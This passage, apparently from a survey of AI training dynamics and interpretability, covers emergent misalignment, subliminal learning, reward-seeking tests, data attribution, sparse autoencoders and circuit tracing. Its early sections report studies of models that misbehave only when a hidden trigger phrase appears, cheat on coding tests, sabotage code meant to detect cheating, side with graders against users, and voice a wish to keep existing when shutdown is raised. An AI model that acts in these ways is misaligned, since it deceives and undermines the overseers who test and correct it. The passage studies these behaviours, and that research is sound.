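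Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it to teach a security class. The flaws alone therefore cannot be the cause; the effect depended on what they implied about whoever wrote the reply. In another version, the code was insecure only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained that phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

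Later work made the effect easier to produce. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, and produced it in a larger one by adding a single column-times-row component, the kind Cai and colleagues studied.

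The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning changes how likely it is to imitate each one. A malicious writer is more likely to produce sabotaged code, so each of the thousands of examples multiplies the odds that the writer is malicious, much as rewards do in the calculation above. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this in GPT-4o's activations. One direction became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, and the pretraining text that activated it most included quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering a normal model towards this direction made it misaligned, and steering a misaligned model away from it improved its behaviour. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was also enough to restore its good behaviour.

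A model can learn to write bad code and stay the same elsewhere. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this by penalising any change in behaviour outside the chosen subject. But the broad solution, which changes behaviour elsewhere too, reached a lower loss for the same size of change to the weights and was more stable when the researchers perturbed it, so gradient descent finds it first. This fits the persona explanation, since a general switch of character takes only a small change to the weights if pretraining has already built the characters.

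The same kind of generalisation can occur without any bad behaviour in the data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model began to answer questions on unrelated topics as if it were the nineteenth century, and listed the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

All these experiments used data that researchers had chosen for the purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary development. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production runs. When the model began to cheat, it also behaved worse on other kinds of tests. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of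 cases. Adding one line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable reduced the model's misalignment on other tests by 75 to 90 per cent, although it still cheated almost constantly.

This remedy, called inoculation prompting, supports the idea that a model generalises from what an action implies about whoever does it. How well it works is less certain. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the prompt is supposed to make cheating count as following instructions, but that training might still strengthen reward-seeking, only in particular settings. Researchers cannot yet predict which will happen.

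### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a person reading the training data could see the flawed code. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues used training data with no such visible clue. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a prompt saying that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the new copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

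Models also passed on misalignment in this way. The team collected number lists from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model fine-tuned on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open questions. Lists from a normal model had almost no such effect.

The numbers do not seem to contain a message that a model could read. The preference did not appear when the researchers put the lists in a prompt instead of training a model on them. It also generally did not pass between models with different starting weights, such as from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5.

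Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose a teacher and a student both begin with weights θ₀, and fine-tuning moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. For some input, let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs change when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

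Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so learning from the teacher's outputs on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher, and normally moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas the owl experiment took many steps on sampled tokens. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends mostly on rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. Ignoring those positions in training removed most of the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it too. Subliminal learning is therefore fragile. It matters most to developers who train new models on the output of earlier ones from the same family, because a new model may still pick up a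 bad trait after the text has been filtered for bad content.

### Testing whether a model aims at its grader

If a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically in training, telling them apart requires an experiment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what a model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards cause its behaviour.

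Researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The more the copies' behaviour differed in line with what their graders rewarded, the more reward-seeking the model was. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

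They applied the method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate before it was given any documents. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because all of them discussed honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

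A second test used morally neutral questions, such as whether code should contain single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers generally rose during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend towards the grader was much stronger on some evaluations than on others. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

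The method shows that a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, but it doesn't show why. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain type of task, so a result on coding may not hold for conversation.

The finding has not held for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher who posts as vigji (2026) reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is smaller and less capable than o3, and it may know too little about graders or have had too little reinforcement learning. One negative result cannot show which of these explains the difference, but it counts against the idea that any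 amount of RLVR produces reward-seeking.

### Which traits spread, and why

A theory of training dynamics would explain such differences and ideally predict them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Its main quantities are a trait's rate, which is how often a model shows the trait, and the training pressures that raise or lower that rate.

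Basic calculus shows why it makes sense to separate the pressures. If T is the rate of a trait and R is the average reward, one small step of training changes T by about

ΔT ≈ η ∇T · ∇R

A trait can become more common because outputs that show it earn more reward, or because weight changes that improve rewards on some other task happen to increase it. These causes need different remedies, but the increase alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

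The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them gets 1,000. With 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10 updates, but the general strategy still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL*, a separate analysis of a toy model, similarly finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. The boundary at which it becomes dominant is nearly a straight line when variety and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

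But doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, and varied training environments alone do not favour reward-seeking over it. The outcome depends on how likely each strategy was at the start and on how often graders reward something other than what users want. This suggests that developers who add environments should worry about the quality of the graders at least as much as the number of environments.

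Van der Weij and colleagues checked their decomposition on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. Such checks can show that the decomposition accounts for changes in traits researchers know how to count. Predicting the character of a new frontier model would be much harder, because someone would have to identify the important traits and estimate the pressures on them before the training run. The o3 results are also a weak test of the prediction about variety, because they compare earlier and later checkpoints of one run. A proper test would hold the amount of computing fixed and change only the number of environments.

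### Tracing a trait back to its data

Training-data attribution approaches the problem from the other end. It starts with something a model does and asks which training examples were responsible. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates how the model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. For an example z and a quantity f, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, the influence is

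I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

Here ∇L(z; θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights can move before the gradients from other examples counteract the change.

The simplest "model" is an average. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which minimises the total squared distance to the four numbers. The influence of the 10 on the average is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing the 10 takes away its weight of 1/4, so the formula predicts that the average will fall by 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. The true average of the other three numbers is 2. The formula correctly predicts a fall but underestimates it, because it treats a large change in weight as if it were very small.

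Language models need more drastic approximations, because H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 70 billion weights. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters by treating layers separately, replacing each layer's part of H with a product of much smaller matrices, and considering only the MLP weights. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which never happens with large models. In practice, it estimates what would happen if training continued from the present weights with z counting slightly more and a penalty on moving far from those weights. It does not estimate what would have happened if the model had never seen z.

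Grosse and colleagues prompted models with the prospect of shutdown, and the responses expressed a wish to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passage had only the words "continue existing" in common with the response. For the largest model, influential passages were about survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. But influence almost vanished when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in a training passage, which suggests that the method, the models or both depended heavily on wording.

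Barez and colleagues survey several alternatives. TracIn multiplies the gradients of the training example and the test example at several checkpoints and adds up the products, so it doesn't need H. The datamodels method is more direct. It involves training many models on different subsets of the data, then using the results to predict the effect of each example. This takes far too much compute for a frontier model, but TRAK approximates it with less. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match a model's output word for word. It is fast, but a match doesn't show that the passage caused the output, and the search can miss passages that did cause it but are worded differently.

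The experiments earlier in this section show why these methods seldom explain a whole trait. A preference for owls can come from thousands of number lists, each with a tiny effect, and the effects of many examples do not simply add up. Emergent misalignment depends on both the insecure code and the characters that the model learned from its pretraining text, so neither dataset causes it alone. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so tracing a habit to a successful attempt leaves open why the model made that attempt. Reading a model's activations can suggest where to look, and researchers have sometimes traced a behaviour to faulty training data this way. Hardly anyone outside the companies has the training data that these methods require.

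## How concepts are stored in a model's activations

If a model treats a baseball bat and a cave bat differently, the difference must show up somewhere in its activations. Most individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore mostly look for concepts in directions, which are particular combinations of many neurons or of many entries in the residual stream.

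### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis makes this idea precise. For an input x, it describes the activation vector h as

h(x) ≈ Σ ρ(j) w(j)

where w(j) is a fixed direction for property j, and ρ(j) is how strongly x has that property. Linear probes and steering both rely on this hypothesis, since a probe measures a concept along its direction and steering adds more of that direction.

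Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the claim that concepts are stored as directions, in which every concept has one, from a weak version, in which some do. There is good evidence for the weak version. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues studied a transformer trained only on written lists of chess moves. Linear probes on its activations recovered the position of the pieces with a score of 0.98 out of 1, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). A high score can be misleading, however. Probes on a network with random weights still scored 0.89 for whether a player could castle, because that depends a good deal on how long the game has gone on.

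A probe can detect only a property that researchers thought to look for. Listing every concept in a layer is difficult because the layer probably holds more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Three colours in two dimensions

A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with public weights, has 2,304 dimensions, which seems too few for everything the model can tell apart. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks get around this limit by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition is also a candidate explanation for scaling laws.

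The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colours to illustrate it, so call the features red, green and blue, and set their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these is −1/2. Suppose only red is present, with strength 1, so that h = w₁. Taking the dot product of h with each direction gives readings of 1 for red, −1/2 for green and −1/2 for blue. The two false readings are interference. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the correct values, (1, 0, 0).

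If red and green are both present with strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the rectifier turns them into (1/2, 1/2, 0). The colours are right, but each appears at half its true strength. If green were less than half as strong as red, its reading would be negative and the rectifier would set it to zero. With all three colours at equal strength, the directions add up to zero, so the vector is the same as for no colour at all, and no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

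Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. If three colours each appear independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more coincide in about 3 in 10,000 cases. If each appears 30 per cent of the time, two or more coincide in 22 per cent of cases. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store and recover sparse features, the features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The researchers thought it very unclear which of these results would carry over to real models.

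Spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features. If k features out of d are present at once, the best decoding methods need a width that grows only as k log(d/k), so the total number of features matters far less than how many are active together. Simple linear readings need a width that grows almost as k², so a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is missing. For example, suppose two features point in opposite directions along a single line, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are, while a reading with a rectifier becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer.

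Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't overlap. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, researchers should be able to work out the list from many examples. Neuroscientists and engineers studied this problem for decades before language models existed. Researchers now usually use a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network trained on the model's activations.

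Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer one:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU is the rectifier, and W_enc and b_enc are learned. Researchers call the entries of z latents. Many papers also call them features, but that name presumes that the model itself uses them. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for the model's 2,304 dimensions. Depending on the run, an average of only 80 to 320 latents were above zero at a given token. This short list of active latents and their strengths is the sparse code.

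The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the code:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent, so ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z(i)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity in the code. The triangle shows why both are needed. Because w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, the vector for pure red equals both w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Both codes reconstruct it perfectly, but the activity penalty is λ for w₁ and 4λ for 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃.

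An autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate, so engineers usually fix the length of each column at 1. The penalty also makes latents too small. If a feature's true strength is 1, the value of z that minimises (1 − z)² + λz is 1 − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty on size. TopK autoencoders, for instance, keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero.

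Latents start out unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can then test the description by asking another language model to use it to predict which new passages will activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 passages for each latent, half of which activated it, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

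### From small models to Claude

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. They found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terms, and many of these latents were easier to describe than the models' neurons.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. The largest had 33.5 million latents. Some latents responded to security flaws in code, and others to bias, flattery, deception or the pursuit of power. When the researchers held one of these latents at a chosen value while the model ran, the model's output usually changed in the way the latent's label suggested. This was the first detailed look inside a production model, but Shi and colleagues note that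 the examples were chosen for their success and that the strength of the interventions was tuned by hand. Templeton's team expected a complete list of the model's concepts to be orders of magnitude longer than theirs.

OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-4 in the same period, and Google DeepMind published more than 400 for its Gemma 2 models, an effort that took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3.

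### Whether latents are the model's own units

Early researchers hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might one day let someone check that the model will never lie. That would require the autoencoder to find the features the model actually uses. Nobody has a list of those features for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data whose features they knew.

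Researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 at a time, using some directions far more often than others. They then trained four types of autoencoder on the sums, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type found only 3 of the 3,200 directions and still explained 67 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that make them up.

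In a second experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn very little. In one version the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

| Test | Fully trained | Best restricted version |
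|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from the label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test involves edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

These results are damaging, but most of the restricted versions were not fully random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a semi-fixed direction has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of being able to line up fully with a given feature, but it doesn't have to line up fully. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 that can point anywhere. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the limit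 to 0.95 shrinks the free component to 0.31, but the score for changing facts falls only to 0.68, compared with about 0.55 when directions are frozen completely. The concept-detection score of 0.69, however, did come from completely frozen directions, so that test provides almost no evidence about whether the directions are meaningful. The team presents its work as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict on autoencoders.

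The chess model allows a fairer comparison because the position of the pieces is known. Autoencoders trained on its activations scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a network with random weights, so they had clearly captured something the model had learned. But linear probes scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the autoencoders did not capture all the information about the board in the activations.

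### Different runs, different latents

An autoencoder's weights start at random values, which should not affect the result if the autoencoder finds the model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, then matched up the latents in each pair as well as possible. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of latents had a close counterpart in the other run. On a much smaller model the figure was 42 per cent, and even across nine runs, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had good labels. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

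The problem is less severe for smaller autoencoders and for those trained with the original penalty, which learn more similar latents from run to run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time on average, though most latents recurred either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing the stable latents hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

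The unstable latents were more than noise, though, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divided that region differently, so a claim about what the region contains may hold in a new run even when a claim about one latent in it does not.

### Splitting and absorption

Some faults follow directly from the loss function. When researchers make an autoencoder larger, one latent often splits into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks, which is an improvement. It might instead split into several latents that respond to the word in different contexts without separating its meanings. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that splitting can occur even when the data contains no finer categories to find. They generated data from only two clusters,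 and over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary.

Absorption is more misleading. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption*, using latents for the first letter of a word. Suppose a model represents most words beginning with S by a direction s, and the word "short" by s + t, where t is a separate direction at right angles to s. If a dictionary has one latent for s and one for t, both are active on "short" and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. In a second dictionary, the latent for t points along s + t instead, and the latent for s is inactive on "short". With columns of length 1, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty falls to √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the latent for "begins with S" has an exception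 that its label doesn't mention.

In Gemma 2 2B, a latent that tracked words beginning with S quite well did not activate on "short", but a latent for that particular word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. This kind of absorption affected up to about 35 per cent of cases across the autoencoders that the team tested. Someone monitoring a model with a latent labelled "deception" could therefore miss kinds of deception that have their own latents.

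Changing the size of the dictionary does not get rid of these problems. Larger ones usually split and absorb more, while smaller ones merge features that tend to occur together. Nor does size seem to close the gap in reconstruction. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with

0.186 + 2.708 W^−0.317

where W is the number of latents. The formula gives 22 per cent for a million latents and 19 per cent for infinitely many. The second figure is an extrapolation, and the remainder may include features that are not sparse, which this method is badly suited to finding.

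### Simple probes and unreliable tests

Simpler methods usually work better than autoencoders for a concept that someone can name in advance. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and test data unlike the training data, but ordinary probes did better on average in all of them. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways to steer a model towards a concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and steering with an autoencoder latent scored 0.165. Part of that gap came from poorly chosen latents. When later researchers chose latents using labelled examples, the results came close to those of fine-tuning but remained below those of prompting.

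Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar trouble on a safety-related task and announced in March 2025 that it was giving autoencoders lower priority. It still published a new collection of them for its Gemma 3 models later that year.

Better autoencoders might lead to different findings, but developers need reliable tests to tell which autoencoders are better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. One is meant to measure how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association. On artificial data, it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other often gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained.

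The remaining measures were better but often too noisy for the comparisons researchers make. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starts each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which the artificial data had already shown to be a poor guide to whether the features are right. On several other measures, a different variant scored best for each random start. The most dependable measure of quality used probes on 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. Some of the reported progress in autoencoder design may therefore be due to chance.

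### Finding hypotheses

Defenders of autoencoders can accept most of this and reply that the tool is meant for exploration. Researchers must choose a concept before they train a probe for it, whereas an autoencoder can turn up one that nobody had considered. They can then test that concept by other means, so it does little harm if a different run would have produced a different one. For instance, OpenAI's researchers used an autoencoder to find the direction they linked to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

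Latents have also been used to reduce a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant cue. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from text, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. They then identified the 67 latents in a small model, Pythia-70M, that most affected the classifier's answers. A person read examples for each and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier handled worst rose from 24 to 76 per cent, and to 89 per cent after retraining. Switching off 55 randomly chosen latents had no effect.

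No one had to supply examples in which gender did not predict profession, as a probe or ordinary retraining would have required. But the person did know which kind of clue was irrelevant, and the experiment covered only one task with one deliberately introduced flaw. In Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 18 to 50 per cent before retraining. The experiment shows that imperfect latents can be useful, whether or not they are the units the model itself uses. To trace a computation, researchers often use a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that imitates what a layer does to its input.

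### Circles, curves and larger shapes

Autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction, and some features may have a different shape. Days of the week are the best-known example. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. On a circle, day k can sit at

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

so that Monday follows Sunday and moving forward n days is a rotation by n sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the activations in the plane of the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

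This shows that the plane holds most of the information the model needs for the task, but not that the model calculates by rotating around it. GPT-2 has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that a similar circle can appear when a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small space, so circles may be a by-product of ordinary superposition.

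Whatever their origin, such shapes would explain some of the problems with autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that several latents together covered a curved shape, each responding most strongly to one part of it. On the shape that represents years, some latents responded to a decade and others to the final digit. The label on each latent could therefore be accurate without describing the whole shape. Because a curve can be divided in many ways, different training runs would naturally produce different latents. Bhalla's team and others now look for groups of latents that belong together, for example by checking which ones are active at the same time.

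Barez and colleagues mention the more radical view that features may not always be stored objects and may instead emerge from the way a model's circuits run. If so, no dictionary of activations would be complete, and an explanation would have to start from the computation.

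## How computations are traced from input to output

Researchers look for circuits to work out how the features in one layer of a model produce those in the next, which even a complete list of features would not explain. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers first found circuits in image models, and later in transformers small enough to analyze by hand.

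### Induction heads

Suppose a text begins "plum kite drum plum". If the pattern repeats, the next word will be "kite". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers make this prediction:

1. A *previous-token head* copies information from each position to the next, so the vector at "kite" now also records that "plum" came before it.
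2. In a later layer, an *induction head* computes a query at the final "plum" that matches the key of any position with "plum" just before it. Most of its attention therefore goes to "kite".
3. The induction head copies "kite" to the final position, which raises the score of "kite" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because "kite" and the final "plum" share no information at the start. The rule works for any tokens, including those in random sequences the model cannot have memorised.

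Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the fall in loss from early to late tokens in a text. They studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, in the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. "Function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shared by the examples in a prompt, are now a rival explanation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two kinds of head.

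### Addition on a circle

Researchers have a more complete account of a network trained on a single task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

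From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. Its embedding places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs through the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine, which amounts to rotating a's point by b steps. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c with a weighted sum of

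cos(w(a + b − c))

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. One value of k would not be enough, because with k = 14 alone an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They also explained the delay by showing that the rotation circuit had grown gradually and that test accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay (a standard pressure towards small weights) removed the memorised answers.

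Researchers have evidence for every step of the calculation that uses this circle, which they lack for the circles that represent days of the week in language models. But the network had one layer and performed one task, and the researchers could test it on every possible input.

### Building a model that people can read

MLP layers are the main reason it is hard to trace a circuit through a large model. A feature in these layers is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored using transcoders to get around this problem. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary, so it can replace the layer. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs a single set of activations.

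Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made this the basis of a full procedure. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer, and each can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the feature strengths, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, as in a sparse autoencoder.

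Letting features skip layers makes explanations shorter, sometimes misleadingly so. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers when each layer has its own transcoder, but this interaction disappears in the cross-layer version. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reproduces the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties favored this.

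Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50 per cent of prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features still had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

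The replacement model is wrong half the time, which would make it a poor explanation of the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add error terms to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and they hold the attention proportions and rescaling factors fixed at the values recorded from the real model on that prompt. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original because the researchers built it to, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and holding the attention proportions fixed leaves out why the model moved information from one position to another.

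The benefit is that features now affect one another linearly. The direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is

a(s) × w(s→t)

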